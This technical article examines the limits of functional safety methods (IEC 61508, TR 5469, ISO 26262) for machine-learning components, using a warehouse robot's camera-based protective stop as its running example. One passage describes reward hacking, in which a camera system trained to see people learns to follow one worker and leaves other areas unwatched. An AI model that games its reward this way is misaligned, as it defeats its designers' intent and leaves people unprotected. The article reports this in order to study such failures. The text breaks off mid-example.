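# Limits of functional safety methods for AI that cannot be fully described or evaluated

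## What functional safety asks of a protective function

Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with protective functions, such as the emergency stop on a lathe or the circuit that shuts off the gas when a burner's flame goes out. Engineers try to make each function dependable enough to reduce the risk from one specified hazard to an acceptable level. Their basic standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, and committees for machinery, process plants, railways and road vehicles have written their own standards on the same pattern.

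Artificial intelligence fits badly into this practice. A neural network can recognize people in camera images well enough to be an attractive trigger for a brake, but nobody wrote the rules it uses, and nobody can test it on every image it will receive. The main guidance on the problem is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a non-binding technical report from January 2024, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces in full. A successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in development, and its third part was still a committee draft in April 2026.

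### Hazard, risk and safety function

TR 5469, which takes its vocabulary from IEC 61508, gives the example of a robot that carries goods around a warehouse where people also walk. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, here the robot's moving mass. A hazardous event is one that may result in harm, such as someone stepping out from behind a shelf into the robot's path. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, given the current state of the art. Safety is freedom from risk above that level, so a machine can be safe in this sense and still, very occasionally, hurt someone.

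IEC 61508 ranks three ways to lower a risk. The first is to design the danger out, for example by building a lighter and slower robot. The second is to add guards and protective devices, and the last is to give users information, such as warning signs and training. Functional safety belongs to the second step. Its basic unit is the safety function, which brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, in respect of a specific hazardous event. For the robot, the safe state is standing still, and a protective stop is the function that halts it when a person comes too close. (An emergency stop does the same when somebody presses a button.) *Control systems*, from Britain's workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, treats everything the function needs in order to work as safety-related, including utilities, so a battery that powers a protective stop counts as part of it.

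That definition ties a safety function to one specific hazardous event, so someone must identify the event before defining the function. IEC 61508 ensures this by organizing the work into a life cycle of sixteen phases.

The first two phases, concept and scope, define the equipment and its boundary. In the third, hazard and risk analysis, engineers list the hazardous events and estimate how likely each one is and how severe its consequences could be. From this list they derive overall safety requirements, such as that the robot must stop before it touches anyone. They then allocate the requirements between a speed limit, which reduces part of the risk, and the protective stop, which must cover the rest, and they set a limit on how often the stop may fail. Three planning phases follow, for operation and maintenance, for validation and for installation. The ninth phase produces the safety requirements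 specification, on which all later work depends. For the robot, it would specify what the stop must detect, at what distance and within what time.

Nobody builds hardware or writes code until the tenth phase. Phase eleven covers other measures, such as barriers. The remaining phases are, in order, installation, overall validation, operation with maintenance and repair, modification, and decommissioning. Engineers may repeat a phase, but TR 5469 notes that they must then account for the effect on every other phase the change touches. For example, a software update in the fifth year of service can require engineers to revisit the hazard analysis.

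### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by how often they may fail dangerously, meaning that the protection is missing when someone needs it. The grades, called safety integrity levels (SILs), run from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. The failure limits for each level depend on how often the function has to act. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) describes three modes of operation. In low demand mode, the function acts at most once a year; a home smoke alarm is the usual example. In high demand mode, it acts more than once a year. In continuous mode, it keeps the equipment safe as part of normal running. The measure for low demand mode is the average probability of a dangerous failure on demand, and for the other two it is the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour.

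| SIL | Low demand: probability of dangerous failure per demand | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour | Upper limit per hour, as time between failures of one machine running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | about 11,400 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | about 1,140 years |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | about 114 years |
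| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | about 11 years |

The tolerable risk determines the SIL that a protective function needs. In an invented example, a storage tank would overfill once in ten years without protection, and its owner can accept one overfill in 5,000 years. The shut-off function may then fail on at most one demand in 500. That is a probability of 0.002, which falls in the band for SIL 2.

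The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, is still in force. Voting on the final draft of a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC (2026) still lists that edition as in development. An earlier draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), contains two restrictions. First, no single safety-related system may have a target below 10⁻⁵ per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour, because these limits represent what relatively complex systems can currently achieve. Second, a SIL applies to a complete safety function, so "SIL 2 camera" loosely describes a camera that is fit to form part of a SIL 2 function.

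### Random and systematic failures

The table groups all dangerous failures together, but engineers deal with them in two quite different ways, depending on where they come from. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault is an abnormal condition that may reduce a unit's ability to do its job, such as a cracked solder joint. An error is a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the true one, such as a wrong distance reading caused by the cracked joint. A failure is the end of the required function, or its operation in some way other than required, such as a robot driving on when it should stop.

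A random hardware failure comes from physical degradation. Thousands of identical relays are in service at any time, so a manufacturer can estimate a failure rate by counting how many fail. If a part fails dangerously at a constant rate λ and nobody notices until the next test, with tests T hours apart, the chance of a failure within one interval is about λT. A failed part stays broken for half an interval on average, so the probability that the part is broken at any given moment is about λT/2. With λ at one failure per million hours and a yearly test (8,760 hours), this probability is 0.0044, in the SIL 2 band for low demand. Monthly testing lowers it to 0.0004, in the SIL 3 band. Counting and testing can therefore quantify and reduce the risk from random hardware failures, but IEC 61508 also constrains the architecture, so the probability alone does not determine the SIL.

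Identical redundant channels and periodic tests do not protect against systematic failures. A systematic failure has a fixed cause, such as a mistake in the specification or the code, which can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation. Every copy of the product contains the mistake and fails under the same conditions, so a second identical channel fails at the same time as the first. A monthly test that checks whether the relay still opens will not reveal that the specification leaves out people who crouch.

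An old analysis by the British regulator, HSE, shows how much such mistakes matter. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* reports that inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44% of the 34 control system incidents analysed. Changes made after the system entered service caused 20%, design and implementation 15%, operation and maintenance another 15%, and installation and commissioning 6%. Nearly two thirds of the incidents were therefore due to faults that existed before operation began. The sample is small, and a regulator's files are not a random selection. The analysis also dates from 1995, although HSE's *Out of control* (2003) reissued it unchanged and held that its findings still applied. Even with generous allowance for these limits, specification is the largest single cause by some distance.

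When safety functions consisted of relays and wires, engineers worried mostly about random failures. Software does not wear out, so all its failures are systematic, and nobody has a reliable way to put a rate on undiscovered mistakes. IEC 61508 therefore prescribes techniques to guard against them. Part 3, on software, contains long tables of these techniques, from coding rules to formal proof, and marks how strongly each is recommended at each SIL. At higher SILs, developers must use more of them or justify leaving them out. The third edition also distinguishes more clearly between the SIL that a function needs and the "systematic capability" that a component has reached, a grade for the care taken against systematic failure.

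IEC acknowledges that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", and bases the requirements on industry experience and judgement. It still allows developers to claim that a function achieves its numerical target if they have met all the requirements. The figure for SIL 2 software, fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, is therefore a convention. The profession accepts it because the developers met the SIL 2 requirements, although nobody has measured the failure rate.

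This may well be reasonable, given decades of practice with conventional software, but it makes the claim depend on the list. If the list does not apply to the way developers built a component, they have no basis for claiming the number, however well the component works.

### A function that someone can write down first

The list depends on having a specification that engineers can trace and test. For example, the specification for a light curtain, a row of beams in front of a press, might read, "When any beam breaks, cut the power to the motor within 20 milliseconds." An engineer can trace that requirement to the circuit and code that carry it out, and can trace any line of code back to the requirement it serves. A tester can break each beam in turn and measure how long the power takes to cut off.

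The life cycle assumes that developers can specify the function beforehand, trace it into the design and check the result against the specification. The third edition relies on these three abilities even more. In its software part, IEC (2026) gathers the traceability requirements into one table for the whole software life cycle and adds requirements on regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, describes the traditional safety argument in similar terms. The developer shows that the system behaves deterministically and that this behaviour is safe across everything the system does. The IET sees a gap between that argument and the way developers build AI, and expects alternative safety arguments to fill it.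 The IEC has not tried to close the gap in IEC 61508 itself. Where existing methods cover an AI component only in part, it refers developers to the additional requirements of TS 22440, which is unfinished.

### How a trained model comes about

Developers train a model on examples. For a network that estimates distance from camera images, each example is an image paired with the true distance to whatever appears at each pixel, perhaps measured with a laser scanner. Developers collect many of these examples and choose the network's architecture, which is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations that turns an image into a grid of distances. The operations contain adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions of them. Before training, the parameter values are more or less arbitrary, and so is the output.

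Training is the search for better values. The developers choose a loss function, which measures how far the outputs lie from the true answers. With N images x₁ to x_N, measured distances d₁ to d_N, and a network f with parameters θ, a simple choice is the average error:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ |f_θ(xᵢ) − dᵢ|

A training program computes which direction to move each parameter to make L smaller, moves each one a small step that way, and repeats this many thousands of times. When the developers are satisfied, they freeze the parameters. From then on the model only performs inference, which means it applies fixed operations with the frozen parameters to an image and outputs a grid of distances. The same image always gives the same grid, provided the software and hardware compute in the same way.

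Nobody in this procedure states what a person looks like or how to tell one from a pallet. According to TR 5469, the choice of training data, together with the loss function, replaces the specification of how the component should behave. The architecture contains little information about the purpose of the application. The parameters hold that information, and in complex models such as neural networks they are often too complicated for anyone to understand, analyse and verify. An engineer who opens the file finds several million numbers, none of which corresponds to a written requirement.

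The word "validation" can cause confusion between machine learning engineers and safety engineers because they use it differently. In machine learning, validation is a step inside training, when developers test the partly trained model on held-out data to see whether it has converged and they can stop. In safety engineering, validation comes near the end of the life cycle, when engineers show that the installed system meets its safety requirements in its intended use. (Verification checks that each phase has delivered what it should.) A developer can therefore truthfully report that a depth network passed validation before anyone has begun validating the system for safety. TR 5469 uses both words almost entirely in their safety senses.

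### The warehouse robot

TR 5469 gives the example of a mobile robot that moves materials around an industrial warehouse. Its designers have split it into two parts. One part receives tasks by radio from a fleet management system, maps the building and finds the way. The other provides the safety functions, which are an emergency stop, a protective stop, a speed limit and muting (the controlled suspension of a protective function). Only the protective stop uses machine learning. The example assumes that the first part cannot interfere with the second and that the safety functions are independent of one another.

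The stop begins with images from cameras around the robot. A neural network turns each image into a depth image, in which every pixel holds a distance, and conventional software converts that into a three-dimensional view of the surroundings. Other conventional software checks this view for a safety violation, such as an object inside a protected zone, and sends a stop signal to the motor if it finds one. Engineers can validate all of this with existing standards except the network and the depth image it produces. Every later step depends on that depth image, so if the network places a person at six metres who is standing at two, the robot will drive on even though the conventional software works correctly.

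In this example, the robot meets people ten times an hour, and its protective stop has a target of fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour, the upper bound of SIL 2. Both figures are illustrative and do not come from TR 5469. At ten encounters an hour, the stop is well within high demand mode, so the hourly column of the table applies. If every encounter requires a stop, the target allows less than one dangerous failure in ten million encounters. That limit also has to cover failures of the cameras, the processor and the motor's brake.

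It is unclear how the network's mistakes should enter this sum. By the definitions of IEC 61508 they are systematic, because the cause lies in the parameters, which every robot in the fleet shares, and the same image will produce the same wrong distance each time. Engineers following orthodox practice would give them no rate and would check which techniques the developers had used against them. Yet nobody controls the order in which images arrive, and light, clothing and clutter change, so the mistakes look random in the warehouse. TR 5469 notes that deterministic AI models in general can seem probabilistic in a complex environment. Engineers already use statistical reasoning for hardware failures and for software with a long service record, and TR 5469 calls extending it to AI relatively novel.

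## Finding the parts of an AI process that resist description or evaluation

The protective stop on the warehouse robot depends on a neural network, and the network depends on ordinary hardware and software that engineers know how to validate. Engineers first have to separate the network from that hardware and software. TR 5469 calls the parts of such a system technology elements. The processor is at the lowest level and executes machine code. Compilers produce that code from the model, and libraries supply the arithmetic. The model, with its architecture and parameters, is at a higher level, as is the application graph, which connects the model to the cameras and the rest of the software.

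For each element, an engineer can ask whether anyone can write down what it must do, whether anyone can check what it does, and whether the result of the check will stay true. A library routine that multiplies matrices does well on all three. A line of algebra and a rounding tolerance describe it completely, a tester can compare it with a slower reference program, and the result holds until someone changes the version. Compilers take more work. The 2021 *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* lists errors that can enter when developers move a finished model onto its target hardware, such as wrongly represented parameters, too little memory and lost arithmetic precision. However, existing development standards cover this stage, and a tester can compare the model's outputs on the same images before and after compilation. Processors wear out, but engineers can account for that with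 failure rates.

These elements do not depend on what the system is used for. The same matrix routine could serve a warehouse robot or a music recommender. Only the model contains anything about warehouses, and most of that is in the parameters. TR 5469 therefore finds that coding standards suit the libraries but are very difficult to apply to the model. An engineer can still check that the code implements the architecture in the design documents, but this check does not cover the learned parameters or the data that produced them.

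### Five problems with checking learned behaviour

TR 5469 names five problems with verifying and validating such a file. One is that no specification exists before training. If a car must detect every pedestrian on the road, for example, someone would have to define all the forms a pedestrian can take. "An upright human figure" leaves out a person in a wheelchair, and an engineer who adds wheelchairs must then think about scooters, crutches and people carrying mattresses.

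Longer lists do not solve this, because their words are not defined in terms of the input. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) calls this the grounding problem. A formal rule about pedestrians needs a vocabulary, perhaps "head" and "leg", but the component receives an array of pixels, and nobody can say in general which arrays contain a leg.

Training examples stand in for the definition, so gaps in the examples become gaps in the specification. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026), in *PMMA*, point out that common driving data sets such as KITTI and nuScenes do not distinguish pedestrians who use mobility aids from those who do not. They collected more than 28,000 images labelled with this distinction and trained seven detectors on them. They measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds the right objects and places its boxes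 well. The best result was 72.2 for people in self-propelled wheelchairs, 44.1 for pedestrians without an aid and 14.0 for people with canes.

The figure for canes looks alarming partly because the detectors often confused cane users with other pedestrians. That mistake is harmless, since a brake should act for both, but an average precision score does not separate it from missing a person. The people in the images were graduate students pretending to need mobility aids in a university car park on a single day. A developer who trains on these images makes the students' way of walking part of the specification.

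The warehouse robot avoids some of this trouble because its network outputs distances, which a laser scanner can measure, and its stop function does not depend on what the object is. TR 5469 cites sensor standards, such as IEC 61496, that express person detection as a number of pixels or measurement samples that must return a value within a tolerance. Developers can specify that requirement regardless of the software used, but they still cannot describe every image for which it must hold.

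Another problem is that nobody can separate one learned behaviour from the rest. In conventional safety software, engineers assign one or more countermeasures to each hazard and usually design them not to interfere with each other, so that they can test each one alone. When the countermeasure consists of extra training images, it acts on parameters that the network uses for everything else. A little calculus shows how. Take one training step on image A, using the absolute error from the previous section, and consider the distance f that the network gives for one pixel. The distance at a pixel in another image, B, changes by about

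Δf(B) ≈ −η · s · ∇f(A)·∇f(B)

Here η is the size of the step, and s is +1 if the network overestimated the distance in A and −1 if it underestimated it. Each gradient ∇f lists how strongly the output depends on each parameter. The change is zero only if no parameter has a nonzero value in both lists or the products of the paired values cancel out. There is little reason to expect either in a network with shared parameters.

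Suppose the robot has nearly hit a forklift's forks because the network placed them too far away. The developers add several thousand pictures of forks, and training reduces the network's estimate of their distance. It also reduces the estimate for any image whose gradient points the same way, so the robot may begin to stop for painted lines on the floor. The estimate increases for images whose gradients point the opposite way, and one of these might show a person's legs behind a shelf rail. The developers can't identify these changes from the new pictures, so they have to test every earlier countermeasure again. The white paper leaves open how to find unrequested behaviours that training has added, and how to decide whether they are acceptable.

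Such testing is limited by test coverage. A light curtain with 30 beams has more than a billion combinations of broken and unbroken beams. The circuit diagram shows that any broken beam cuts the power, so 30 tests, one for each beam, cover the logic. Good testing of ordinary software also relies on the design, because the branches in the code roughly match the cases in the problem. Deep networks typically have no branches. Every image passes through the same operations, so a single test can execute all of the code and reveal almost nothing about how the network will handle the next image. There are about 10^740,000 possible greyscale images at the small size of 640 by 480 pixels, and the network's design gives no indication of how to group them for testing.

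Testers can group images by attributes that seem important to them, but they have to discover which attributes affect the network's performance. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) examined eight detectors and sorted pedestrians by the position of their legs and elbows, the direction they faced and which joints were hidden. Hidden joints in the lower body reduced the detection rate more than a hidden head or upper body, which nobody could have learned by reading the networks' parameters. In a warehouse, where pallets often hide people's legs, a test set of unobstructed people would probably overstate a detector's performance.

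Learned models also seem unpredictable, even with frozen parameters, because no camera delivers exactly the same image twice. With a conventional distance sensor that times a pulse of light, an engineer can predict the effect of a small disturbance, because a timing error of one nanosecond shifts the measured distance by 15 centimetres. No comparable rule exists for a deep network. TR 5469 describes tiny, carefully calculated changes to an image that drastically alter the output, and adds that sensor noise or a hardware fault could also shift it noticeably. Training contributes some of the uncertainty because it relies on a random search. Rueß and Burton (2022) observe in *Safe AI* that a network can therefore be wrong even about images it was trained on.

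In *Is product safety compatible with complex, artificial intelligence?* (2021), KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standardization, reported that designers of the more complex systems could not satisfactorily explain a system's behaviour even after the event. Such explanations would help engineers correct the design after an accident.

Drift, the last of the five problems, can invalidate a test result that was correct when the test was run. TR 5469 distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs move away from the training data, from concept drift, in which the right output changes. Replacing the lamps in a warehouse or installing a camera that has a slightly different sensor causes data drift. Concept drift occurs, for example, when a machine starts to run faster, so that a distance that used to be safe no longer is, although the sensor readings look the same.

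Splitting the robot into elements shows which parts each kind of drift affects. Its depth network is exposed to data drift but hardly to concept drift, since a distance of two metres is the same at any speed. The minimum safe distance is a setting in the conventional software, which an engineer can find and change. Retraining the network for new lamps is much more work, because it changes the parameters and brings back the problem of inseparable behaviours.

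### From hand-set parameters to learning in service

How far these problems apply depends on how a process gets its parameters and who can judge its output. The easiest case is a rule whose parameters an engineer chose. A robot that travels at v metres per second, takes t seconds to react and brakes at a metres per second squared needs vt + v²/(2a) metres to stop. With v = 1.5, t = 0.2 and a = 1.5, that is 1.05 metres. The engineer can justify every number from a measurement, and TR 5469 allows the ordinary life cycle to be used for the rule, even if the developer markets it as AI.

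A small model that learned its parameters from data is nearly as manageable if people can analyse it afterwards. Suppose a fitted line shows the stopping distance growing by four centimetres for each extra 100 kilograms of load. An engineer can check the slope against the physics of the brake and then use it as ordinary engineering knowledge. A model's size matters more here than its type. TR 5469 warns that even decision trees, which have a reputation for being readable, quickly grow too complicated to understand in real applications.

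Developers accept the loss of clarity because learned models can do things that written rules cannot. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck, Ferrando et al., 2026), a research workshop report, describes the choice as a compromise because symbolic approaches, which reason with explicit rules, are often easier to verify, while machine learning typically handles large problems better.

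Deep perception networks, such as the robot's depth network, have all five problems, but they do have a test oracle, a source that testers can use to check whether an output was right. The depth network's oracle is the laser scanner. For a pedestrian detector, people mark the pedestrians in each picture, which works well except in disputed cases.

Reinforcement learning can make an AI system's actions hard to evaluate. The system learns by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward. When two AI systems train by competing with each other, engineers may have no reliable way to tell whether a particular action was correct. They can compare it with the output of a separate, well-tested program, if one exists. A second model trained on the same data is a poor check because it may make the same mistakes.

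The reward can also be wrong. In an example from TR 5469, a camera system earns a reward for detecting people and learns to follow them around, missing critical events elsewhere. In a version with invented numbers, the camera covers four areas, one person works in one of them for the whole shift, and the system earns a point for every minute somebody is in view. Dividing its time equally among the areas earns the system 15 points an hour, while staying on the worker earns it 60 and leaves the other three areas unwatched.

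This behaviour is known as reward hacking. In functional safety terms, it is a specification failure. The designers wanted the system to notice anyone who entered any area, but they rewarded it for minutes with a person in view, and training optimized that reward. More training would make the result worse. A test that used the reward as its measure of success would pass the faulty system with a high score.

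If a model keeps learning in service, its behaviour moves away from what engineers tested, and any earlier result may no longer hold. Learning by trial and error on live equipment is also dangerous, because the system may take a harmful action as one of its trials. Designers can forbid such actions, but then the system collects less data about what is unsafe. The example classification scheme in TR 5469 allows learning during operation only where the AI cannot affect the safety function.

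### General-purpose models

Models that accept any instruction in ordinary language are the hardest to specify, because users supply part of the requirements after the design is finished. *A Survey of Foundation Models for IoT* (2025), which covers large pretrained models in networks of connected devices, finds that the risk increases when untrained users set goals at run time. Their instructions may conflict with safety constraints that nobody stated.

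*The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) examines typed commands to industrial controllers. "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" is acceptable when the light curtain is clear and dangerous when someone has broken a beam. The words are identical, so a model that sees only the words and always gives the same answer must be wrong in one of the two cases. If it instead answers at random, allowing the command with probability q, its expected number of correct answers across the two cases is q + (1 − q) = 1, so even a more intelligent model that sees only the words cannot do better on average.

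They then tested four small models, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, on 15 pairs of this kind. A model solved a pair only if it allowed the safe case and denied the unsafe one. With the text alone, no model solved more than one pair. When the prompt also contained the safety rules and the machine's state, the four models solved 13, 11, 4 and 0 pairs. An ordinary program that applied the rules solved all 15, but this shows only that the inputs were sufficient, because the same rules had defined the right answers. Larger models would very likely do better than these four when given the state, but without it they face the same limit.

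The experiment also showed that a model's answers can change considerably with how the prompt is written. Taukoor and colleagues added the rules to the prompt but left out the machine's state, so it still lacked the fact needed to decide. One model, which had given a clear verdict in all 50 test cases, now gave no clear verdict in 37 of them. Another went from denying every command to denying 82%. Some of the missing verdicts may reflect caution and others a badly formatted reply, but the counts do not distinguish them. Either way, a tester's view of each model would have depended on which prompt they used.

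Vision-language-action models extend the difficulty to robots. These models use a single network to turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements (*Vision-Language-Action Safety*, 2026). In the warehouse robot, engineers can compare the depth image between the network and the brake with a measurement. A single network from camera to motor need not produce any intermediate output that engineers can check in this way. According to *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), these robots may act dangerously because they misperceive their surroundings, generalize poorly or misread an instruction. Without an intermediate output to check, a tester who sees the arm swing the wrong way may be unable to tell which of these was the cause.

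*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a safety benchmark with 13 categories, found that changes to the scene and to what these robots see reduced safety far more than ordinary changes of language did. Developers who test many phrasings in one tidy laboratory would therefore probably miss the changes that reduce safety most. They also can't rely on existing tests to cover those changes, because *Vision-Language-Action Safety* concludes that the development of safety benchmarks has not kept up with what the models can do.

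### Whether ordinary software is any different

A sceptic could reply that no one fully understands a large conventional program either. Farrell and colleagues concede that many of the difficulties they discuss also affect conventional systems. Safety engineers have worked for decades without a measured rate for systematic failures. A programmer who wrote a pedestrian detector by hand would also struggle to define "pedestrian".

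Rueß and Burton use the term "open context" for an environment that nobody can specify well enough to define the desired behaviour under every set of conditions. A public road is an open context whatever software the car runs. The lack of a definition of a pedestrian therefore comes from the nature of roads and people, and machine learning mainly makes it tempting to start building without one.

Hand-written software and trained networks differ in how engineers can correct an incomplete description. Suppose a hand-written detector ignores crouching people because it discards anything shorter than 1.2 metres. An engineer can find that threshold, lower it, list the functions that use it and repeat the relevant tests. The description is still incomplete, but the engineer has improved one part without changing the rest. A trained network contains no such threshold, so engineers usually add data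 and train it further, which can change the output for every image.

Learned behaviour also depends on chance in a way that written code does not. Two teams that follow the same procedure with different samples of images will get models that make different mistakes. The white paper notes that software standards deal only with systematic errors, and concludes that in their current form they do not apply to software based on machine learning. That conclusion is fair for the learned parameters but too broad for the whole system, since the same document applies existing standards to the implementation.

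Tolerable risk depends on the harm that people will accept, and a worker's broken leg is no more acceptable when a network caused it. TR 5469 takes this view and keeps the required level of safety independent of the technology. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that tolerable risk is hard to determine for an AI system, because nobody can quantify its novel failures as engineers have done for control systems. This is another argument for a difference, but a weaker one. For a stop with one defined hazard, the difficulty is in showing that the network meets the target. The argument is stronger for general-purpose models, because nobody has a complete list of their hazards.

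The table applies the three questions to each kind of component. Its order is approximate because a frozen general-purpose model is harder to describe than a small model that keeps learning, but its test results stay valid longer.

| Part of the process | Can someone write down what it must do? | Can someone check what it does? | Will the result stay true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor, compilers, libraries | Yes | Yes, with existing methods | Yes, with fixed versions and an allowance for wear |
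| Hand-set parameters | Yes | Yes | While the stated assumptions hold |
| Small learned model | Usually, sometimes only after training | Yes, by analysing the parameters | Until the process it describes changes |
| Deep perception network | The output, but not every input | On samples only | Until the inputs drift |
| Reinforcement learning without a test oracle | As a reward, which may miss the intention | Poorly, since no one can say which action was right | Until the surroundings change |
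| Model that learns in service | For its limits and its starting version | One version at a time | No |
| General-purpose model | No, because users add tasks later | For selected tasks, prompts and scenes | For the same version and similar use |

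## Which established methods still work on a trained model

Annex A of TR 5469 assesses each technique in the tables of IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard, for use with AI. By far the most common assessment is "Applicable to AI technology elements as well", which could easily lead a reader to conclude that little needs to change.

A note at the head of the annex rules out that reading by limiting the tables to Class I elements, which TR 5469 defines as those that developers can build and review with existing functional safety standards. The warehouse robot's depth network is in Class II, where those standards suffice only in part. Because Class I is defined by its fit with existing standards, the annex's finding that the old methods apply there is unsurprising. "Applicable" also means only that an engineer can carry out the technique, not that the result supports the same conclusion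 as it would in ordinary software.

The more informative rows separate the libraries from the model. The annex flatly rejects only one method, stateless software design, in which the output does not depend on stored history. It calls this method "not appropriate" for AI elements and gives no reason. This is odd, because a frozen network that computes each depth image from the current picture alone is about as stateless as software can be.

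### Two earlier audits of the car standard

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) had asked the same question years earlier about ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard derived from IEC 61508. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, they counted 75 techniques in the standard's software part. Of these, 34 apply to single units of software, the only level at which the researchers would allow machine learning. They sorted the 34 into those that work unchanged, those that need adapting and those that do not apply.

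About 40% of the techniques in ISO 26262 did not apply at all because they concern written code. Many of those that worked unchanged treat the component as a closed box, regardless of how it was built. The standard grades risk from A (lowest) to D (highest). Most of the strongly recommended techniques that still applied were for the lower grades, so the standard lost the most techniques where the risk was highest.

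In 2018, Salay and Czarnecki published a longer audit, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, which counted 83 methods. They calculated how much of the standard's verification (reviews and analyses) and testing would survive if developers lacked a specification or could not read the implementation. For each grade the score is

S = Σ C(m)·R(m) / Σ R(m)

Here C(m) is 1 if method m still works and 0 if not, and R(m) is 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one. The scores below are averages over the four grades.

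| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but a readable implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but an unreadable implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

A deep perception network usually lacks both a full specification and a readable implementation. The audit did not score this combination, but it rules out any method that needs either one, so the scores would be at most 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing.

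These figures are dated, because both audits cover the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, which has since been replaced. Other engineers might also have judged some techniques differently. The scores in both audits are for the learned component itself, which explains most of the gap between them and the more favorable assessments in Annex A.

### Requirements and traceability

The table shows whether each family of techniques works on the learned parameters. All of them work as before on the code around the model.

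| Technique family | What it shows in ordinary software | What it shows for a trained model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and traceability | Every requirement leads to code and tests, and all code serves a requirement | Requirements lead to the model and its tests, but to no particular parameters | Weakens |
| Coding standards | The code avoids constructs that often hide mistakes | Nothing about the parameters | Fails |
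| Static analysis | Certain faults are absent | The arithmetic runs properly and on time | Fails for learned behaviour |
| Structural test coverage | Tests have exercised all of the logic | Tests have exercised the arithmetic | Fails |
| Black-box testing | The program meets its requirements on representative inputs | The model met them on the inputs tried | Weakens |
| Probabilistic testing | Failures are rarer than a limit, for a stated pattern of use | The same | Transfers |
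| Formal proof | A stated property holds for every input | The same, if the model is small enough and someone can state the property | Weakens |
| Change control | Engineers know what changed and what it affected | Engineers know which version is in use, but not what a change affected | Transfers for records, weakens for impact |

The warehouse robot must stop before touching anyone. An engineer can trace this requirement to a required detection range, then to a tolerance on the distances in the depth image, and then to the tests of that tolerance. All these links are between documents, and Annex A is right to call them applicable. In ordinary software, the engineer could also trace the requirement to the lines of code that implement it, but in a trained model the engineer can trace it only as far as the file of parameters.

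Salay and Czarnecki proposed a partial solution in which developers write requirements for the data and the strongest partial specification they can. The specification consists of conditions that every pair of input and output must satisfy, such as that nothing taller than eight feet counts as a pedestrian. A condition can also relate two inputs. For example, if the robot's camera image is mirrored, the depth image should be mirrored too. Such a condition applies to an unlimited number of images, not only those in a training set. But it still leaves most of the behaviour unspecified, since a network could satisfy the mirror rule and get every distance wrong.

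They also wanted developers to justify using machine learning at all. Nobody can fully specify "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters", but engineers can specify "detect obstacles within 10 meters" and program it using radar or laser sensors. The obstacle rule is stricter, because every pedestrian is an obstacle, and it is enough for many purposes. The designers of the warehouse robot would have to explain why they need a camera network when a laser scanner measures distance directly.

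### Coding standards and static analysis

Coding standards for safety software restrict pointers, recursion and automatic type conversion because programmers make mistakes with them that reviewers overlook. The program that runs a network can satisfy these rules with little effort. The network's parameters cannot break them because they are stored numbers and contain no code.

TR 5469 suggests adapting the rule limiting module size by counting nodes, connections or layers instead of lines of code. The original rule keeps a module short enough for a reviewer to follow. A smaller network may well be easier to analyse, but even a few hundred parameters are hard to follow. Salay and colleagues would rewrite such rules in terms of their purpose. The ban on using a variable name twice, for example, exists to prevent confusion, so the standard could instead require some accepted technique that makes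 an implementation clearer. For deep networks this mostly restates the problem, because developers do not know how to make them clear.

Static analysis means examining a program without running it. It can find a variable that the program reads before setting, or a calculation that writes outside its memory. These checks are worth doing on the code around a model. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, first issued in March 2023, the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf cites a case in which a "Not a Number" error, the result of an undefined calculation such as zero divided by zero, led to uncontrolled acceleration. Engineers also have to know the longest time a program can take. Static analysis may establish this more easily than usual for a network that performs the same operations on every image.

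Reviews by people work less well, because reviewers can't read a deep network. In a walk-through, reviewers step through the program together and look for bad logic. Salay and Czarnecki observed that the lack of a specification wouldn't by itself prevent a walk-through of a pedestrian detector, since everyone is an expert on what a pedestrian looks like.

### Full coverage and a wrong distance

Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests have run. Statement coverage counts the instructions that have run, and branch coverage counts the decision outcomes that have occurred. A stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests to show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

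A small invented network shows how this breaks down. It takes the reading r of a distance sensor, in metres, and should correct any error. The sensor happens to be accurate, so the right output is simply r. The robot must stop if the output is below 2. The network has three neurons, each of which subtracts a threshold from the reading and returns zero if the result is negative:

a = max(0, r − 1), b = max(0, r − 1.5), c = max(0, r − 2)

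y = r + 4a − 8b + 4c

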